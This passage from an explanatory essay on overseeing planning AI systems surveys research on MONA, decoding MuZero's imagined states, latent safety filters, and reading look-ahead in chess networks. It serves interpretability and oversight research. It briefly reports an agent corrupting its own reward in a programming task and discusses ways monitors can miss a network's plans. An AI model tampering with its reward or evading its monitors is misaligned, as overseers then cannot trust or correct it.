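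Byrnes expects the drawback to be much larger outside games. An agent designing an aircraft might propose asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. To reward that proposal over a million others that look equally sensible, an auditor might have to redo much of the design work. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah are more hopeful, because an agent could still outperform people by working faster and at a larger scale, or by finding a new strategy and explaining why it would work.

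Nobody knows how much performance a strong planner would lose under MONA, and the loss depends heavily on the quality of the reward that MONA gives up. A chess program would lose good moves and gain little safety, because a win is already a reliable reward. In the programming task, where the agent could corrupt its own reward, MONA produced better code than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

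## Can MuZero's imagined states be read?

An overseer who has to forecast an action's effects could start from the agent's own predictions. In MuZero, these predictions are latent states, which people can't read directly, but researchers have trained networks called decoders to turn them into pictures. What a decoder can recover depends on what the model had to represent.

### What a value-equivalent model has to predict

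Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define value equivalence using the Bellman update, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning. Take any function v that gives each state a number. For a policy π, the update at state s is:

T v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here a is the action that π chooses, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over anything random. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if, for every policy and function in those sets, this update gives the same result in both models at every state.

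The two sets determine how much of the world a model has to get right. Many different models qualify when the sets are small. Adding policies and functions rules models out, and once the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues relax the requirement to proper value equivalence, which means that each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment. Many wrong models can meet this standard even when the set contains every policy.

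The delivery robot from earlier shows how such a model can merge two worlds. Crossing the flower bed from the gate to the doorstep earns the robot nothing, and then delivering the parcel earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. In one world the crossing crushes the flowers, and in the other they spring back. A model that always predicts undamaged flowers gives the right value for the gate in both worlds, because the doorstep is worth 1 whether or not the flowers are crushed. We now add a function f that equals 1 if the flowers are crushed and 0 if they aren't.

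| Calculation at the gate | Flowers crushed | Flowers spring back | Model that predicts no damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of crossing | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Update using f | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

If f is in the set of functions, the model is wrong about the first world. If it isn't, nothing counts against the model. (The example assumes policies that ignore the flowers. A robot that turned back on seeing crushed flowers would have different values in the two worlds.)

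MuZero's training includes nothing like f. The 2020 paper lists the functions it uses as value predictions and parts of the policy. The flowers appear in the camera image that the representation function receives, but the loss doesn't reward keeping them in the latent state at the root. Every later node derives from the root, so damage to the flowers can be missing from the whole tree. More simulations would then only add nodes without it, and even a perfect translation of the latent states wouldn't reveal the damage to an overseer.

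A value-equivalent model can also contain impossible moves. Grimm and colleagues followed the best policy through a properly value-equivalent model of Four Rooms, a small grid world. The model made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but its errors balanced out and every policy had the correct value. MuZero's training requires even less. The 2021 paper connects MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence for the agent's current policy only, while the paper's guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies.

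### Imagined states that differ from observed ones

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, plotted the latent states of small MuZero agents. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The plots largely recovered the car's position and velocity, although the agents had never trained to predict either. Both affect the car's chance of reaching the top, so a model that predicts values well would be likely to keep them.

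They then computed the latent states of a successful run in two ways. First they encoded every real observation with the representation function. Then they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the dynamics function along the same actions. The two sequences describe the same moments, but they lay in completely different parts of the latent space, and this happened again in repeated experiments. MuZero's loss has no term that keeps the two sequences together.

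A probe fitted to latent states from real screens may fail on the imagined states in the search tree, which are the ones an overseer wants to read. Researchers can instead fit the probe to imagined states by pairing each one with the observation that followed in the real game. Without a simulator, though, they can do this only for actions the agent took, because they have no observations for the branches it rejected.

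De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. One penalised the distance between the imagined state and the encoded one, and the other trained a decoder to recover the observation from the imagined state. Both brought the imagined and encoded sequences closer together and sped up learning in MountainCar, but neither helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole. The agents still solved MountainCar when they saw the real state only once every ten steps, so the mismatch did less harm than one might expect.

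### Decoded boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games. They trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, using a loss that included the difference between the decoder's reconstruction and the real observation at the starting position and at each of five unrolled steps. For the Atari games, they also added a loss term that pulled imagined states towards states encoded from real observations. They compared each agent with one trained without a decoder.

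| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 by 9 board) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on overall playing strength, which agrees with an earlier result by Hamrick and colleagues. The 89-point gain in Go could easily come from differences between training runs. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the extra loss terms, the Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. The models were also small and used only 16 or 18 simulations per move during training, so a full-size MuZero might behave differently.

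The decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in recent training games. In the Atari games, the decoder got the outlines of most objects right, but it missed the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. It made these errors even when it worked from a real screen, before any unrolling.

The pictures got worse as the model unrolled further. The boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects degraded most, and the pictures stopped matching the real game closely once the model unrolled past the five steps used in training. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps.

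The decoder also did worse on states from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered in its own games. It drew blurred, misplaced stones in the board games and left out bricks, ghosts and the ball in the Atari games. The pictures are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an overseer would probably most want to check the agent's predictions.

### Impossible positions with accurate values

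In Gomoku, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to get five in a row wins. Guei and colleagues decoded part of a search tree from this game and drew the true board next to each decoded one. The decoder reproduced the legal positions accurately, but the decoded boards were blurred at a node where the search had placed a stone on an occupied point and at another where White completed five in a row after Black had already won.

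The values were much more reliable than the boards. White's late five in a row didn't change the model's estimate that Black had won. To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model through 500 games and for 100 steps past the end of each, and the values stayed accurate for about ten of those extra steps. Search nodes past the end of a game become more common as the game nears its end and as the search gets larger, because the search runs out of legal moves to examine.

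A node can therefore represent an impossible state and still supply a useful number. In Tug of War, predicting play past the end of the game led the agent to rate a losing action above a better one, but the same kind of mistake did no harm in the Gomoku tree. This complicates the case for grading transitions, because a grader who checked only whether each state was possible would give both nodes the same bad mark.

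The grader could separate them by also checking the value. Once a game is over, the rules determine the result, so a program can test whether every node past the end has the right value. For other nodes, an overseer who has the rules can replay the actions from the root and study the real position, without decoding anything. This would make MuZero's values as open to inspection as AlphaZero's. But it wouldn't reveal what the model represents at each node, and it only works in tasks with known rules.

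Guei and colleagues take the blur as a sign that the model is unfamiliar with a state, and suggest that researchers could use decoded pictures to look for weaknesses. An overseer could use the blur to choose which nodes to examine first, though the Gomoku values show that a blurred node is not necessarily harmful.

### How averaging hides errors

MuZero can play well with inaccurate nodes partly because its search averages the values in a subtree. Suppose the true value of an action is μ and the network's estimates at n nodes below it have errors δ₁ to δₙ. The mean that the search uses is:

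μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n

If μ is 0.2 and the four estimates in a subtree are 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, every node is wrong by at least 0.3 but the mean is exactly right. If all four estimates are 0.3, every node is too high by only 0.1, and so is the mean. A grader who accepted any estimate within 0.2 of the truth would reject every node in the first subtree and accept every node in the second, although only the second gives the search a wrong mean.

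Guei and colleagues found that in Go, averaging over 15 or 30 unrolled steps gave much smaller errors than single estimates, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors mostly went in one direction. But their measure compares the values of imagined states with the values the same network gives to the real ones, so it shows no error if the network overrates a kind of position in both cases.

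Averaging also has limits in large searches. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move and compared the results with play at 400 simulations. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the number reached the thousands. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors from unrolling build up until they harm the search.

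This explanation fits how the search works. A larger tree extends further past the five steps used in training and includes more actions that the agent would rarely choose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model is less accurate for such actions. The model's errors may not cancel out, because the selection rule favours actions with high estimated values and so returns more often to lines that the network overrates. An overseer of such an agent therefore can't assume that a longer search contains better reasoning.

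### What the planner uses and what the decoder draws

The missing ball in Breakout is evidence that a decoded picture can leave out something the planner uses. An agent could hardly average 359 points without information about where the ball is going. Both the policy prior and the search depend on the latent state at the root, so that state probably contains the information. The decoded picture is 96 by 96 pixels, so a ball covering four pixels would take up 0.04% of it, and leaving the ball out would barely increase the decoder's loss.

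The opposite error is also possible. The decoder trains together with the planner, so its loss pushes the network to store whatever makes the picture accurate, including details that the functions for predicting values and policies may not use. When Guei and colleagues raised the weight of the decoder's loss from 15 to 25 in Breakout, the pictures became much clearer, but the scores showed no clear trend. The added detail may have been useful only to the decoder.

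A decoder can also fill in details from what usually happens. If robots that cross the flower bed nearly always crush the flowers, the decoder could learn to draw crushed flowers whenever the latent state puts the robot in the middle of the bed. The picture would look right even if the latent state contained nothing about flowers. But if someone covered the bed with a board, the decoder would wrongly draw crushed flowers.

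A good reconstruction, like an accurate probe, therefore doesn't show that a fact affects the agent's choice. Researchers could test this by editing the part of a latent state that the decoder reconstructs as a stone and measuring whether the value changes. The decoder experiments didn't include such edits.

Training with a decoder still helps oversight, because the model can no longer leave out everything that doesn't affect reward. Omitting a large flower bed, for example, would make many pixels wrong. But a small side effect, such as a ring knocked off a table, could disappear from the pictures as easily as the ball did.

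### Classifying imagined failures

Robotics researchers have also built graders that work directly on latent states. Their world models learn to predict observations, so the states contain more than rewards and values. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) describe one such grader, a latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. In their main test, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A spill is hard to define with a formula but easy for a person to recognise in a photograph.

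People first labelled camera images as safe or failed. A classifier ℓ then learned to give the latent state z of a safe image a positive number and that of a failed image a negative one. The filter also needs to recognise states in which nothing has spilled yet but a spill is unavoidable. It does this by learning a value that satisfies:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

Taking the maximum means that V is calculated as if the robot takes the safest available action a from now on, and taking the minimum means that V reflects the worst moment along the way. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If that state's V is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, a separate safety policy takes over.

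This grader uses the minimum score on a path, whereas MuZero averages. If the classifier gives four states on a path 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, their mean of 0.33 would pass, but the grader fails the path because of the one state at −0.2. The drawback is that one false alarm can stop a harmless plan.

In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. On one failed attempt, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The learned value had already become negative at step 14, when those blocks began to tip. Across 50 attempts, the filter reduced how often a red block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. On the real robot, with 15 runs in each condition, it reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations. The filter also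 let a human operator lift the bag safely by its open end, but overrode a sharp pull from the closed end.

The filter can only be as good as the world model. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model of a simulated car on data without any right turns, and the filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That error was overly cautious, but a model trained without examples of a certain kind of accident could fail to predict it, which would be dangerous. Even in theory, the method gives an assurance only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier.

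This approach lets imagined states be judged without anyone reading them. People judge real images, and the classifier extends their judgments to imagined states. The approach depends on imagined states resembling observed ones, which MuZero's training does not ensure. But the world model in the Skittles experiment is trained to make its predicted states match the encodings of real images.

### Describing predicted outcomes in words

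A classifier can detect only what it was trained to detect. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) translates predicted latent states into sentences. Its system, FOREWARN, takes 100 short plans from a robot policy and groups them into six. A world model predicts 64 future latent states for each of the six. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) receives a sample of these states in place of its usual image data and describes the outcome, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. The same model then uses the six descriptions to pick the plan that best fits the user's instructions.

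The researchers fine-tuned the vision-language model on descriptions they wrote by hand. They then measured how often different versions of the system correctly described the outcome of two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips.

| What the describing model received | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | 82% |
| Latent states computed from the real outcome | 85% |
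| The present image and the planned actions, with no world model | 37% |
| Images decoded from the prediction, described by GPT-4o | 35% |
| Images of the real outcome, described by GPT-4o | 52% |

Fine-tuning explains much of why latent states seem so much easier to read than decoded pictures. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, and it described even real images correctly only about half the time. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o's scores on real images and on decoded predictions, which suggests that decoding lost some detail but wasn't the main difficulty.

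The descriptions were most useful when the instructions changed. With the original instructions, FOREWARN raised the success rate on the cup task from 30% to 80%, and a classifier trained on the latent states did equally well. The researchers then told the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so it should grasp the rim instead. FOREWARN still succeeded 80% of the time, but the classifier never succeeded, because it had learned that grasping the handle was correct. These rates come from only 20 trials per method.

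FOREWARN comes closer than MuZero to producing a step that a person could grade. A person can read its descriptions and compare them with the instructions, and the descriptions affect the action because the model uses them to choose between plans. However, nearly one in five descriptions was wrong, and an overseer who saw only the descriptions could not tell which.

The method would also be slow on a search tree. Wu and colleagues report that describing six plans takes 1.3 seconds. At that rate, describing 800 nodes would take almost three minutes per move. Describing only the most promising plans would be faster but would have the same weakness as grading only the principal variation.

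The hand-written descriptions also determine what the model learns to mention. Wu and colleagues wrote theirs to capture fine details of the robot's movements, such as which part of an object it grasps. If the arm knocked over a vase while picking up a cup in a predicted future, the model might describe the grip on the cup correctly and leave out the vase.

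## Can look-ahead in a strong chess network be read as steps?

A world model predicts one state after another, so an overseer at least knows which future moment each prediction describes. A network that picks a chess move in a single pass produces no such sequence. The best-studied example is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Leela normally uses this network to guide a tree search, but it also plays well without the search. Researchers have looked inside the network for traces of later moves, as others looked for box routes in the Sokoban network. Chess is a harder test because any plan also depends on what the opponent does.

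### The network without its search

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Every square has its own list of numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes a 64 by 64 table of weights that set how much information one square takes from another. After the last layer, the network scores every legal move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

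Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version of Leela with 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). It learned by imitating searches that an earlier version had run. Without search, a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Such a network might get this strong by recognising patterns, like a knight attacking two pieces at once, without representing any future move.

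### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

To find positions where pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and comes with its principal variation. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They kept a puzzle only if:

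- a much weaker network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves
- Leela's network gave at least 50% to every one of them
- the weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's correct reply

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

The researchers then patched activations from a slightly altered version of each position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. They made the altered version by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed the move that Leela's network preferred but hardly affected the weak network.

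They measured the damage in log odds, which for a probability p are:

ln( p / (1 − p) )

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the target of the first move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to turn 50% into 37%. In the example, the network is choosing a knight move to g6, but its choice depends heavily on what it has stored at h4.

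### How information about the third move reaches the first

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry this information back. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its attention pattern moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

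Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose tables resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

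They also trained a probe to find the third move's target. Because the network's output already reveals the first move's target t, the probe only has to pick the square y with the highest score:

(U hᵧ) · (V hₜ)

Here hᵧ and hₜ are the numbers at the two squares after a given layer, and U and V are the weights the probe learns. Using the numbers after layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

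Together, these experiments are good evidence of look-ahead, because the information can be read from the same square where patching hurts the network's performance. They come close to giving a grader a step such as "and then the rook goes to h4".

### What the filters leave out

Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected positions in which look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how the network chooses ordinary moves, and they don't claim that it uses look-ahead everywhere. Their filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single entry in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other entries combined.

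The 92% figure also depends on forced play. If Black had three reasonable replies to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, so no probe could reliably predict it.

The most serious gap for oversight is that the network solves every puzzle in the set. An overseer mainly wants to read wrong plans, and these experiments contain none. They also can't show whether a probe reads the move the network would play next or the best next move, because the filters make these the same move. The Sokoban probes avoided this problem because they were trained on what the agent later did, whether or not it was wise. Researchers could do the same with Leela by letting the network play on from positions it misjudges and using its later moves as the labels.

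If the probe reads the best move, a grader might see a sound plan even when the network plays a bad move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the correct solution often appears in the middle layers of Leela's network before the final output overrides it.

### Five and seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. It sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same squares, because the average over all puzzles hides large differences. The effect of patching the target square of the fifth move, the solver's third turn, depended on the third and fourth moves.

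| The solver's fifth move | Effect of patching its target square |
|---|---|
| Goes to a new square after the opponent captures the piece that made the third move | Strong |
| Goes to a different square from both the third and fourth moves | Moderate |
| Captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

Third moves followed the same order, and seventh moves partly did. The head in layer 12 also helped carry information back from fifth and seventh moves. Cruz suggests that the network applies one general mechanism at several distances. If so, an overseer might be able to use the same tools on longer plans. But there were exceptions, and the network seems to rely on different heads depending on whether the line ends in checkmate, so a monitor tested only on checkmates could miss other plans.

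The signal weakens for moves further ahead. In one large group of seven-move puzzles, a probe for the seventh move's target square did only slightly better than on a random network, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

The results for the opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Probes could predict the opponent's reply with high accuracy, but patching its square had no significant direct effect unless one of the solver's own moves used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that if patching stops the network from accounting for the opponent's best reply, the solver's first move looks at least as good as before, so its probability has no reason to fall. The network may therefore be using the reply in a way that this test can't detect. Without a better test, a grader could read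 an expected reply but not know whether it affected the choice of move.

Cruz doesn't claim to have distinguished planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to associate a certain sacrifice with a later rook move might give many of the same results. A grader could still read the rook move from such a network, but there might be no calculation behind it to grade.

### Two lines at once

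Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line of play. He used puzzles where the network gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up in each line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and the other conditions. Patching the target square of the first move in one line consistently made the network more likely to choose the other line. Patching the third move's target square often did the same, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. The groups he plotted contained 36 to 111 puzzles each.

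These results are evidence that later moves from both lines influence the decision. Cruz describes the network as considering alternatives, but the network may not compare the lines directly. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so when patching lowers the score of one leading candidate, the other becomes more likely even if its own score hasn't changed.

### Dividing each layer into features

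Probes can detect only the concepts researchers choose to test for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break down the whole computation of BT4, a newer and larger version of Leela's network, without choosing the concepts first. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

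Their method uses sparse replacement layers, which approximate each part of the network with a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. For the part of a layer that processes each square separately, the replacement computes:

z = TopK(W x + b)

ŷ = D z + d

Here x is the list of numbers going into that part of the layer at one square, W and D are learned weights, and b and d are learned constants. TopK keeps the 30 highest of 16,384 feature values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the output ŷ as close as possible to the original layer's output. A similar replacement for the attention heads also shows which squares each feature takes its information from. The approximation explains more than 60% of the variation in every layer's output, so it could miss nearly 40% in the worst layers.

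Three chess players then rated samples of features from 1 to 5, first on whether each feature responded to a consistent pattern and then on how complex that pattern seemed. Two of the players had chess ratings above 2000 and the third above 1000. They also rated the network's original units, called neurons, without knowing which items were features and which were neurons.

| What the players rated | Consistency | Complexity |
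|---|---|---|
| Features that process one square | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Features that carry information between squares | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Original neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The features are clearly easier to understand than the neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and checked how well each rule matched its feature. The rule for the player's own pawns matched perfectly. The rule for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen matched less well. Only 67% of the feature's activations fitted the rule, and the feature was active on only 10% of the squares where the rule applied. The network may divide such threats into finer types than the rule does.

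### Reasoning pathways

To find which features matter for a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features (200 in their case study) and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. They call the result the move's reasoning pathway.

One pathway represents a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by checkmate with a rook on h4, the same combination that Jenner and colleagues use as an example. It includes a feature for the black pawn's defence of g6, a group of features for the rook's attack at h4, and others that carry information from h4 back to g6. A different method applied to a larger network therefore found the same kind of look-ahead and more of the reasons behind it.

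In Lin and colleagues' most detailed case, the network fails to prefer an immediate checkmate. White can mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn, and 26.1% to a different queen capture. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and because Black's rook defends g7 but not h7. Lin and colleagues changed several of the features involved.

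| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the link from the bishop to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "defended by the opponent's rook" feature to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature for that pawn | 90.6% |

Copying the rook feature gives the clearest result. Adding the false information that the rook defends h7 makes the checkmate much less likely, as it should. The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret because subtracting a feature twice leaves a negative amount of it, which may never occur in normal play.

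Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the pawn on g2. In their account, the pawn makes White's queen and defences look secure, which biases the network towards a cautious move. Removing the pawn, or the feature that detects it, fixes the error. But intervening on the steps in between had small effects. Suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised the checkmate's probability by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats to g7 lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. How the pawn leads to the network's decision is still mostly unexplained.

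This position also shows a problem with grading features one at a time. The bishop protects h7, the rook doesn't defend it, and there is a white pawn on g2, so a grader would mark all three facts correct. Yet the network still prefers the wrong move. The error seems to be in how much weight the network gives each fact, which a grader wouldn't discover by checking whether the facts are true.

### Why the pathways don't form a list of steps

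Lin and colleagues next compared the pathways for the network's two most probable moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| The network strongly prefers one move | 1.63% |
| The top two moves have similar probabilities | 8.39% |
| The top two moves use the same piece | 13.7% |
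| Features chosen at random | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means the two moves share about 13 of their 100 features. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, compared with 1.8% for features in the rival pathway. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network works out its candidate moves in parallel.

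The method may exaggerate how separate the moves are. It selects features by their effect on a move's probability, and a feature that raised the scores of all legal moves equally would leave every probability unchanged. Some shared computation could therefore be missing from both pathways.

Even so, this arrangement doesn't fit well with process-based supervision, which usually assumes that a system takes one step, then uses the result in the next. AlphaZero's search works this way. In the five-simulation tree, the search switched to B because it had just found a value of −0.6 below A, and the record shows that order. In Leela's network, every layer updates the information about all the candidate moves at once, so a grader can't find a point where the network finishes with one move and starts on another.

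The order of the layers doesn't match the order of the moves either. Information about the rook's later move travels back to the square where the network scores the knight's earlier move. The network can also represent the same fact several times. Lin and colleagues found features for the bishop's control of h7 in three layers, and removing any one of these features has little effect. If a grader penalised one, the others could still supply the same information.

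The network may not compare moves in a separate step. In the missed checkmate, its final scores were 2.26 for the pawn capture and 2.04 for the queen move. Converting these scores to probabilities makes the pawn capture e⁰·²² ≈ 1.25 times as likely as the queen move. A grader could object to this result but might find no earlier point at which the network ranked the pawn capture higher.

An overseer could instead treat each pathway as an unordered set of considerations for one candidate move, more like a list of reasons for and against it than a proof or a worked solution. The grader could check whether the reasons were true and whether an important one was missing, but would also need some way to judge how much weight each one was given.

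### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Many of the features above describe simple facts, which a program can check, but a strong network may also use ideas that people don't have words for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human games lack.

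They used AlphaZero's search tree to decide what to look for in its network. For a given position, they took the line that the search preferred and a worse line from the same tree, then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the better and worse lines. If the inequality holds, the quantity that v measures is at least as high in the better line as in the worse one after every move, so it may be part of the reason for choosing the better line. The paper also reverses the inequality to look for concepts that the better line avoids. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested a simpler form of the method on known concepts. On new positions, the weights gave the right ordering 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces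 were present, 92% for themes from a set of strategy exercises, and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish.

Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of their candidate concepts using a test that involved teaching them to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them equally well. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

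| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The study was small and had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

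One puzzle shows how hard these plans are to judge. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king less protected. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. A grader who judged the bishop move without seeing this line might reasonably call it a waste of time.

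The study suggests that some of the world's best players can learn to recognise part of what AlphaZero is doing. As graders, though, they would still have disagreed with more than half of its moves on these deliberately difficult puzzles. Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily make them better graders, because players scored a point for matching AlphaZero's preferred move even if it was a mistake. The study didn't test whether they understood an idea well enough to see when it fails, which a grader needs to do.

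The grandmasters also saw only positions and lines, never a name or description for any concept. They could explain some individual moves, such as a quiet queen move that stopped an enemy knight from reaching a strong square. But Schut and colleagues found it difficult to say exactly what the examples of a concept have in common. An overseer could show a grader such examples, but couldn't yet give the grader a written step to mark.

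### What a grader could mark today

Facts about attack and defence are the most practical units to grade. If the network's "defended by the opponent's rook" feature is active on a square that the rook doesn't defend, a program can detect the error from the rules of chess, and the copying experiment shows that such an error can change the move. The label is also reliable when the feature is active, since 99.3% of its activations fit the rule. But the feature is active on only 23.8% of the squares where the rule applies, so a grader couldn't treat its absence as an error.

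Coverage is a much larger problem. Lin and colleagues report rule checks for 21 of the replacement layers' roughly 490,000 features, and a single position produces about 57,600 activations. They tried using language models to label more features, but the results were unreliable. A program could therefore grade a few well-understood facts across millions of positions, but a full review of even one decision is not currently feasible.

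A grader could also grade the solver's next move in a forced line. The probe supplies the move, and a conventional engine such as Stockfish can check whether it works in the position after the opponent's reply. This would help find right moves with wrong follow-ups, but nobody has measured the probe's accuracy in such cases. A grader might be able to check the fifth move in some kinds of puzzle, but the signal for the seventh is too weak.

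In quiet positions with many reasonable replies, researchers haven't shown that the network looks ahead at all, so a grader might have no future move to grade. Nor is there a readable record of how the network compares candidate moves, beyond their final scores. In these positions, an overseer would learn more by turning Leela's search back on and grading the positions in its search tree, although the same network would still produce the values in that tree.

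## Does the visible plan decide the action?

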